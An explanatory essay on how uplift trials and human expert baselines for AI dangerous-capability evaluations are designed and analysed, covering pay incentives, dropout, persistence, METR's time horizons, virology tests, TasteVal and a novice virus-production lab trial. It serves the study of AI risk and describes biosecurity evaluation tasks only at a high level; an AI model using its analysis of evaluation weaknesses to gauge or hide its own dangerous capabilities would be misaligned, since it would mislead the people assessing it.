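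The same bonus can motivate the groups differently. A £100 bonus for complete success is worth £5 on average to a participant with a 5% chance of success and £40 to one with a 40% chance. Controls who realise they are unlikely to earn it may stop trying. Paying for each correct answer or completed step gives people who will probably fail the whole task a chance to earn something.

Researchers can also test whether pay matters. In one of two online experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) randomly varied a bonus between £0.50 and £4, on top of a base rate of about £12 an hour. An uplift study could do the same and compare uplift at each pay level. If METR had offered some of its new programmers $150 an hour and others $50, it could have measured how many refusals were due to the rate of pay.

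### Expectations and discouraged controls

Participants in an uplift study usually know whether they have the model, and this knowledge can change how they behave. A placebo can keep patients in a drug trial from knowing which group they are in, but a chatbot has no convincing placebo.

Several programmers in METR's study said that taking part had led them to overuse AI in unproductive ways. METR found no clear difference in slowdown between those who said they had used AI normally and those who said they had experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The programmers also believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down, so studies shouldn't rely on participants' own estimates of uplift.

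Controls may be discouraged if they volunteered to try a powerful new model and are then told to use a search engine. They may put in less effort, which inflates the measured uplift, or try harder to prove that they don't need the model, which shrinks it. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the controls became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them. That would fit with discouragement, but the trial did not show that discouragement affected their work.

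METR's design reduces this problem because each programmer worked both with and without AI, so nobody had to go without AI for the whole study. The drawback is that participants can choose which tasks to submit, as METR's follow-up showed. A study with separate groups could instead promise the control group access to the model after the final test.

Observation also affects effort. The jsdom maintainer wrote that METR's screen recordings kept him from getting distracted, because he knew someone might watch them. If people normally lose focus more often when they work without AI, recording them would raise the control condition's performance above its everyday level and reduce the measured uplift.

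### What to do about people who quit

Suppose a trial assigns 50 people to each group. Twenty people in the treatment group succeed and ten in the control group do, but 15 controls quit before the end. If the researchers count the quitters as failures, the success rates are 40% and 20%, and the uplift ratio is 2.0. If they leave the quitters out, the control group's success rate rises to 29% (10 out of 35), and the ratio falls to 1.4.

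Leaving out people who quit amounts to assuming they would have done as well as those who stayed. The table shows the result under different assumptions about how well the 15 quitters would have done.

| If they had stayed, the 15 quitters would have | Control score | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failed | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Succeeded in 2 cases | 24% | 16 points | 1.7 |
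| Succeeded as often as those who stayed | 29% | 11 points | 1.4 |
| All succeeded | 50% | −10 points | 0.8 |

The last row is very unlikely, but the trial's data can't rule it out. People who quit were probably struggling more than those who stayed, so the most plausible ratio is between 1.4 and 2.0.

Counting participants who quit as failures correctly measures the effect of giving people access to a model, because one way a model can help is by keeping people going. The result may be wrong for someone who would never quit. A determined attacker without AI would have carried on where the 15 volunteers stopped, and might eventually have succeeded.

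Studies often report results only for people who finished. The three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* left out everyone who stopped early. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an experiment on writing with AI, recruited 342 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the 297 who completed both writing tasks. Nearly all of the other 45 had no usable final essay. Only 159 people came back for a follow-up survey. Returning gave them a small chance to win more than £30, which may be a weak incentive.

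Dropout was less of a concern in the two persuasion experiments. In one, 4.0% of the 8,412 people randomly assigned dropped out before giving their final answers, and in the other, 2.9% of 10,317 did. There was no sign that some conditions lost more people than others, so losses this small can't have changed the results much.

In METR's first trial, programmers also left similar numbers of tasks unfinished when they could use AI (six) and when they couldn't (seven). They deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the task turned out to be too hard, and METR's review found no sign that the rules on AI were the reason. Among programmers who finished everything, AI made tasks take 21% longer, close to the main result of 19%. In the follow-up, some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, which could bias the comparison.

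### Can paid volunteers stand in for determined attackers?

The Los Alamos pilot is a small example of how persistence affects uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly divided them into two groups of five. The control group had the internet but no AI, and the treatment group had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, each person tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Anyone who failed could try again after brief guidance from an expert.

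| Outcome | Control group | Treatment group | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

With five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study was too small for statistically significant results. The expert's help may also explain some of the improvement on the second attempt. But the ratio fell from 3.0 to 1.3 once people could try again, and it would also fall in a large trial if repeated attempts gave the controls time to catch up.

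Suppose that attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, which is 5% without a model and 15% with one. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Without the model | With the model | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2.0 |
| 30 | 79% | 99% | 21 points | 1.3 |

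A trial that gives volunteers one attempt would therefore overstate the ratio for a persistent attacker but understate how many percentage points the model adds. A very persistent attacker may eventually succeed without the model, in which case the model mainly saves time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the size of the treatment group on how persistent an attacker would be. Their rule of thumb is to divide 1 by the probability that the attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If a highly dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up each time, the treatment group should have at least 100 people, because the study should be able to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time.

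A group of 100 is a low minimum for that purpose. If each person has a 1% chance of success, 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people. A hundred people who try once also differ from one person who tries a hundred times, because that person learns from their mistakes. The rule doesn't set a size for the control group. Romero-Severson and colleagues care more about observing how people use AI than about testing for significance, but without enough controls, a single success in the treatment group doesn't show that the model was responsible.

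Money can only partly make up for the difference in motivation between participants and attackers. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that pay could imitate an attacker's motivation, but could also attract people who mainly want the money and approach the task differently. Pay must not be so high that it pressures people into taking part or makes them feel indebted to the researchers. A volunteer who earns a modest bonus can also quit without losing much, while an attacker may have spent years on a plan.

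Volunteers also have advantages that attackers lack. The Los Alamos participants received all the materials and equipment they needed, and an expert helped when they got stuck. Anthropic acknowledges that its written trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a much weaker test than a real-world one, because it didn't test hands-on skill, access to materials and equipment, or persistence. To be cautious, Anthropic still applied its real-world ratio limits to the written trial.

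Researchers could measure persistence instead of assuming it. They could pay for each attempt, let participants decide after every failure whether to try again, and record when each person stops. This would give separate estimates of how often attempts succeed and how soon people give up. Researchers could then use those estimates to calculate the uplift for attackers who are more persistent than any volunteer.

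## Human experts as the yardstick for AI working alone

Uplift trials compare people with and without AI access. When a developer announces that its model outperforms experts, the model has worked alone, and the experts' scores come from a separate exercise. The organisers of that exercise decide who counts as an expert, how long the experts have, what they may look up, how their pay depends on their results and how many of them attempt each task. The organisers must also combine several people's scores into one number, and the method they choose can by itself change whether the model outscores the experts.

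### One model against five experts

Suppose that five experts take the same test and score 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%, and that a model scores 45%.

| Yardstick | Experts' score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 30% | 15 points |
| Mean of the experts | 34% | 11 points |
| Best expert | 60% | −15 points |
| Pooled team (a question counts if any expert got it right) | 60% to 100% | −15 to −55 points |

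The model beats four of the five experts, so its developer could truthfully say that it outperforms 80% of them, and a critic could truthfully say that the best expert beats it by 15 points. The experts' pooled score depends on how much their knowledge overlaps. It is 60% if the best expert correctly answered every question that any of the others did, and it could reach 100% if they knew different things.

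This result depends heavily on the strongest expert, without whom the mean would have been 27.5% and the model would have beaten everyone in the study. Five people are also too few to estimate the average expert's score precisely. If scores in the profession roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 15% to 53%, which includes the model's 45%.

A further weakness of the best expert's score as a yardstick is that it tends to rise with the number of people tested. Suppose that experts average 34% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of two people will score about 40% on average, the best of five about 46% and the best of ten about 49%. A model at 45% would usually beat the best expert in a small study and lose to the best expert in a large one, even though the experts in both are equally good.

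In the 2024 system card for o1, one of its first reasoning models, OpenAI compared several models with experts on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model beat the median and none beat the consensus, so whether the models outperformed experts depends on which figure is used as the baseline.

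Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a similar split in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, brought about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided them into eight teams, and gave each team 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, solved 22% of them. This was higher than the average team's score but lower than the teams' combined score, which counted a problem as solved if at least one team had solved it.

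The combined score gives the humans eight tries at each problem. If each of eight teams independently solved 20% of the problems, together they would solve 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Real teams do worse because they tend to find the same problems easy, but the advantage is still large. A matched comparison would also give the model eight tries at each problem and count it as solved if any of them was right.

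Pooling also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among eight. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a grader can check the answer. It is much less reasonable for a laboratory plan, because a team with one correct member and four confident colleagues may well choose the wrong plan.

Few published baselines give readers enough information to judge such choices. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues use measurement theory and the AI evaluation literature to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They condense it into a checklist and use it to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers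 some of the same topics and asks developers to justify any summary of the human scores that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

### Virologists and questions in their own field

Biology has some of the most widely quoted expert comparisons. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about the knowledge needed for practical laboratory work. Many are about troubleshooting. According to the technology news site eWeek, the experts who took the test had a doctorate in virology or were working towards one, and models such as GPT-4o were more accurate than most of them.

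Later comparisons have used a text-only subset of the test. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. On the text-only virology questions, the best model's score rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a newer model, reports a score of 52% for Beam, compared with an expert reference of 21.1%.

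An expert score of 21% could mean that the questions are extremely hard, or that the conditions kept the experts from showing what they knew. In a real laboratory, a virologist who is unsure can spend an afternoon reading or ask a colleague. SecureBio's experts in the Scale AI trial worked alone and had at most 30 minutes per question. A model that scores twice as high as virologists under these limits is better at answering these questions quickly. It may not be better than a virologist who has a week and can call colleagues, and that comparison probably matters more to someone planning real work.

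For both the virology test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the expert references come from people who answered only questions suited to their own fields. This makes the references harder to beat, since the same people would presumably have scored lower on the whole test. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, compared with a reference of 31%, which SecureBio says is above the median of the experts.

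If experts answer only some of the questions and the model answers all of them, the two scores may not be comparable. In the invented example below, most of the questions the experts answered came from the easier of two fields, while the model answered equal numbers from each.

| | Easier field | Harder field | Share of questions from the easier field | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 10% | 80% | 42% |
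| Model | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The model is ten points better in both fields but has the lower overall score. If it had answered the experts' mix of questions, it would have scored 52%. The bias could just as easily favor the model, and the overall scores alone don't show which way it runs. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the model on exactly the questions each expert answered and counting how many experts it beats.

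When the lead is as large as 30 points, this kind of mismatch probably doesn't change the conclusion that Beam answers such questions better than the typical expert. It matters more when scores are close or when someone wants to know how large the lead is.

### Human time as the unit of measurement

METR uses human experts in a different way. Instead of comparing scores, it measures how long people take to complete a task and uses that time as the task's difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They fit this curve to each model's results:

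probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time people take on the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero, so the model succeeds half the time when t equals h. Doubling every human time would double every model's horizon, even though no model had improved.

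Most of the tasks come from HCAST, a collection of self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hired skilled professionals, called baseliners, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others who tried it.

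METR used the 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on these tasks. (The paper's main text counts 558 attempts, including those on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research-engineering tasks.) METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. METR (2026) has since estimated that the ordinary average would make the human times about 25% longer, and that different conventions of this kind could shift time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

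For RE-Bench, METR instead told people to do as well as they could in eight hours, and set the pass mark for models at the average score of those who had spent between seven and nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high. This kind of contamination of a human baseline makes models look worse.

### What happens to the failed attempts

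Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and two stop after 8 hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 3 hours. If the two failures count as 8 hours each, the mean rises to about 4.4 hours, and even that is too low, since those two would have needed more than 8 hours. If only the successful times count, a model that solves the task half the time gets credit for a three-hour task when it may deserve credit for a longer one.

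Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter and models look weaker. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be largest on long tasks, where often more than half of the people who tried failed. Epoch AI notes that human success was close to 100% on tasks of a few seconds and about 50% on tasks of an hour.

METR used only successful attempts for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success on each task grows with time would have required far more attempts than it could collect. It also judged that many failures had nothing to do with how hard the task was for a model. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruption. The pay scheme contributed to these failures, since people who were stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving to another task.

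*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the same reasons for distrusting the baselines. People could drop tasks they weren't making progress on, and most attempts effectively ended at eight hours, so a task that takes most professionals 15 hours could enter the data only through the few who finished early.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their formula to the baseliners. People who could spend up to eight hours on a task might be expected to have a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so on this reading a model from April 2025 had already overtaken skilled professionals. Kwa and colleagues reject that reading because they think the pay scheme caused many of the human failures. They are probably right, but the baseliners failed most of the long tasks and are still used to define how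 long those tasks take. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether human failures are counted, and few readers of the headline figure will know that this choice was made.

### Estimated times for the longest tasks

METR could get human times for only 148 of the 169 tasks in its 2025 study, so researchers estimated the rest. Getting these times has become harder as models have improved, because measuring a stronger model requires longer tasks, and each attempt at a long task takes a professional at least a day.

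In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

Recent models are scored mainly on this part of the scale. METR's January update gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and by May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Adding long tasks lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. That interval reflects which tasks METR included and how the model's runs varied, but it takes the human times as given, so it would be just as narrow if most of the estimated times were wrong.

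### Experts who don't know the code

Leaving out failures makes models look weaker, but METR's choice of people probably makes them look stronger. The baseliners were skilled but new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because a professional at work already knows the project.

This effect may be large. Kwa and colleagues gave five real problems from one of METR's code repositories to the repository's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On another, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes and produced a solution that needed changes before METR could use it. The models' success on these problems was consistent with the contractors' times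 but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* treats this as near-proof that METR's figures overstate what models can do. Dividing Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by 5 and by 18 gives a horizon of 64 or about 18 minutes in maintainers' time. The conversion is crude because it rests on five problems and assumes that every task would shrink by the same factor, but it shows that the length of "a five-hour task" can vary greatly depending on who does it. A company deciding whether to replace a freelancer can use the contractors' time, while one deciding whether to replace the engineer who wrote the code needs the maintainers' time.

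Witkin also objects to how METR found and paid its baseliners. They came mainly from its staff's professional networks, and each task had about three successful attempts. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and only the fastest person got a further bonus for speed.

The effect of this scheme depends on whether people had other work waiting. Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average, so the success bonus is $160.

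| Time taken | Total pay for the task | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $480 | $120 |
| 6 hours | $640 | $107 |

Witkin's argument depends on people having only this task to do, so that they earn more by working slowly. METR says the failures happened because people gave up to move on to better-paid tasks, which assumes they could start another task straight away and earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Both situations may have occurred, in which case the pay scheme lengthened some of the times and removed others from the data.

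Witkin has a stronger case when he says that the errors may not cancel out in the trend. METR argues that a consistent error shifts every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. It adds that because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, even an error that grows with length would not affect the doubling time much.

A rough calculation supports METR's claim that the long-run trend would survive errors in the recorded expert times. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If experts really took one eighth of the recorded time on the longest tasks, and the times for the shortest were correct, 3 of those doublings would disappear and a doubling time of 7 months would become about 9. The more recent trend is more fragile. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, so the rise to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is 6.5 doublings. An eightfold error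 at the top would again remove 3 of them and make the doubling time nearly twice as long. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related worry, that errors in the estimated times of long tasks could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

### A benchmark with a deliberately strong baseline

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark by P-Zero Research, takes more care with its experts than most. It tests whether a model can plan good experiments in AI research and draw the right conclusions from them. In each of its eight tasks, a "Researcher", either a model or a person, describes experiments to a "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes and runs the programs and reports back. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. The Coder does not know whether the Researcher is human.

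Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Models and experts were both limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

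The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so their results cover seven, but scoring everyone on those seven gives almost the same figures.)

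The study compares the best of two or more experts with the average of a model's six runs. This favours the experts, so Opus 5.5's lead is more convincing than a lead over the average expert would be. A multiplier below 1 also doesn't mean that a model did worse than the typical expert. Opus 4.8, at 0.84, may well have done better than most participants.

With an average of three experts per task, however, the baseline still depends on who signed up. The confidence intervals come from resampling tasks and runs rather than experts, so they don't show how the result would change with a different 24 experts. Witkin found the same gap in METR's intervals. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier is relative to their baseliners' skill.

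Equal computing time is also only one way to match people and models. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could do much better with the experts' budget, for example by thinking for longer between experiments, so a comparison at equal cost would probably widen the lead. Equal working time would be hard to define, since a model can read a report in seconds and then wait hours for an experiment to finish.

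The experts in TasteVal could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That rule is needed to test whether the model has better judgement than a person. But a laboratory staffing a project in late 2026 is unlikely to stop its researchers from consulting a model, so its choice is between a model alone and an expert with a model, and TasteVal has no group of experts who could use one.

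Each task comes with a fast, reliable score, which real research rarely offers and which probably helps the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. No expert attempted the tasks without scores, so the experts might have slowed down as well. The transcripts give some reason to think people would cope better. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

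Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private because a model may have seen published solutions during training, an advantage that no expert has. Witkin criticizes METR's tasks on this ground. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the time-horizon study, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions. If a model has seen the answers, its success is weak evidence of how it would do on a new task that takes people equally long.

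### When a weak baseline suits a developer

Experts who are rushed, badly matched to the task or paid too little to care will score below their ability, which makes the model look better by comparison. If the five experts in the first example had been given too little time and their mean had fallen from 34% to 24%, the model's lead would have grown from 11 points to 21. When tasks are measured by how long they take people, as in METR's work, slow people make the model appear able to do longer tasks.

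A developer that wants customers or investors benefits from a low human baseline. It can get one without mistreating participants or falsifying scores, by recruiting generalists for a specialist test or by quoting the median when the best expert did much better. A reader who sees only "outperforms experts" cannot tell that the baseline was low.

The incentive can reverse in a safety assessment, where a developer that wants to release a model may prefer to show that it still falls short of experts. This is easier when the baseline is the best person or a pooled team. OpenAI could have used its o1 results either to advertise that every model beat the median expert or to argue that the model was safe because no model beat the expert consensus.

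In a safety test, a weak human baseline is a more cautious error than a strong one. A weak baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is and may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but a strong baseline can hide a danger. For example, a novice who has no virologist to ask gains from a model as good as an average virologist, even if the world's best virologist would easily beat it.

The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. A model could score twice as high as the median expert and still be far below the world-leading specialists described in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The best expert is closer to the right comparison for that threshold, but a study would need to recruit a world-leading specialist, and the best of two or three available volunteers is unlikely to be one.

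## How a score difference becomes "significant uplift"

After a trial, someone has to decide whether the difference between the two scores matters. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic training, and OpenAI's if its help is "meaningful". Readers could take either word to mean that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, that it is large, or that it is dangerous.

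Results are often significant in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose that 43% of the people with a model succeed at a task and 40% of the controls do. With 5,000 people in each group, this small gain is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in only about two trials in a thousand. Now suppose the rates are 55% and 30%, with 20 people in each group. The gain is large but not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one trial in five.

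Whether a gain is dangerous depends on the task and how many people would attempt it. A model that raises the chance of building a mass-casualty weapon from 0.1% to 0.2% might be dangerous if enough people tried, while one that raises success at a school chemistry exercise from 30% to 60% would not be. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the weapon-building gain reliably.

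### Low success rates and sample size

The control group's success rate affects all three judgements. To estimate how many people each group needs, researchers can use a standard approximation:

n = 7.85 × [C(1 − C) + T(1 − T)] ÷ (T − C)²

C is the success rate without the model, and T is the success rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the gap between them (its statistical power) at the 5% significance level in a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction.

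| Control | With the model | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | About 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | About 200 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | About 40 |
| 30% | 35% | 5 points | 1.2 | About 1,400 |

The model doubles the success rate in each of the first four rows, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes more than ten times as many people as detecting one from 30% to 60%. When nearly everyone fails, the groups differ by only a few successes. A low control rate doesn't always make uplift harder to detect, though. As the last row shows, a gain of 5 points is easier to detect from a base of 5% than from a base of 30%.

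Low success rates also make ratios unstable. Suppose that 10 of 100 people with a model succeed, and that each control has a 2% chance of success. The expected ratio is 5, but the observed ratio depends on how many of the 100 controls happen to succeed.

| Controls who succeed | Chance of this happening | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 10 points | Undefined |
| 1 | 27% | 9 points | 10 |
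| 2 | 27% | 8 points | 5 |
| 3 or more | 32% | 7 points or less | 3.3 or less |

One extra success among the controls moves the difference by a single point, but it can halve the ratio.

A similar problem arose in a small study described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Reflection, the developer of Beam. Novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus, some with an early version of Beam and others with a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. One participant with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. The rest of the group scored about 10 combined, so without that one person any ratio of Beam's scores to Kimi's would have been several times higher. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant.

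### The Active Site laboratory trial

Low success rates can affect even a much larger and more careful study, as Active Site's laboratory trial shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

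Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The primary endpoint was finishing all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). A one-sided test for better results with AI gave a p-value of 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four.

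| Task | Control | With AI | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4 points | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 14 points | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | −3 points | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6 points | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
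| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 4 points | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1 point | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.) AI helped most with measuring RNA when judged by ratio, and with cell culture when judged by difference. The RNA estimate is the least certain of the five because few people in either group succeeded at that task. The liquid-measuring and RNA tasks both show a gain of 4 points, but their ratios are 1.05 and 1.58. None of the differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close.

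Other measures favoured the AI group. By an estimate that averages over everyone, including those who never succeeded, its members managed cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02). The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. More people in the AI group did so at 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's shorter summary of the trial gives 16 of 17.)

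That count is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people appear at every step. Anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can carry through to the end. A statistical model of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Getting further through a procedure could matter for someone with more than eight weeks, but the trial didn't run long enough to show whether the AI group would have gone on to finish more tasks.

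### Why the result neither shows uplift nor rules it out

Nine of 153 participants completed the core sequence, four in the AI group and five in the control group. If two more people with AI and two fewer controls had finished, the ratio would have been 2.0 instead of 0.79. Active Site also says in its summary that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The trial was small because its planners expected far more success. At the rates they assumed, 18.8% for controls and 40.4% for people with AI, 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the gap. At the observed control rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI did not double the odds of success.

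Which effects the trial rules out depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which makes both the 21.6-point gain in the plan and the 15-point gain (from 12% to 27%) that experts and forecasters predicted unlikely, at least for those models and that laboratory. But the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62 and includes both the planned ratio of 2.1 and the forecast ratio of 2.25, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success.

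The low rates partly reflect choices about what counted as success. After the trial ended, but before the researchers knew who was in which group, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They had given participants little DNA, and they set the new mark to match what their own staff could achieve. A stricter mark would have left even fewer successes to compare. The researchers suggest that future trials run larger pilots first or give participants more time.

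They also combined all five tasks in a model that they chose after the trial, once it was clear that few people had succeeded. The model uses the result for each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI has any positive effect is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

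This analysis uses more of the data than the primary test, so it is probably the better guide to what happened. It is weaker as proof, because researchers who choose a statistical model after seeing how a trial went can more easily reach a positive result. The interval includes both a small harm and a large benefit. Its upper end, 2.62, is a useful rough ceiling on how much mid-2025 models helped the average novice under these conditions, but the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Skilled users, better software around the models or newer models could all increase the benefit.

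### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Some people took the trial as evidence that a lack of practical skill protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by SecureBio and RAND researchers, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on DNA assembly, the only task where the AI group did worse than the controls.

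To succeed, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. A model can solve this problem on a computer. In the original study, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

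| | People with a workable plan | Share of the 60 who requested materials | Success among people with a workable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 56 | 93% | 21% (12 of 56) |
| SecureBio and RAND recoding | 29 | 48% | 41% (12 of 29) |

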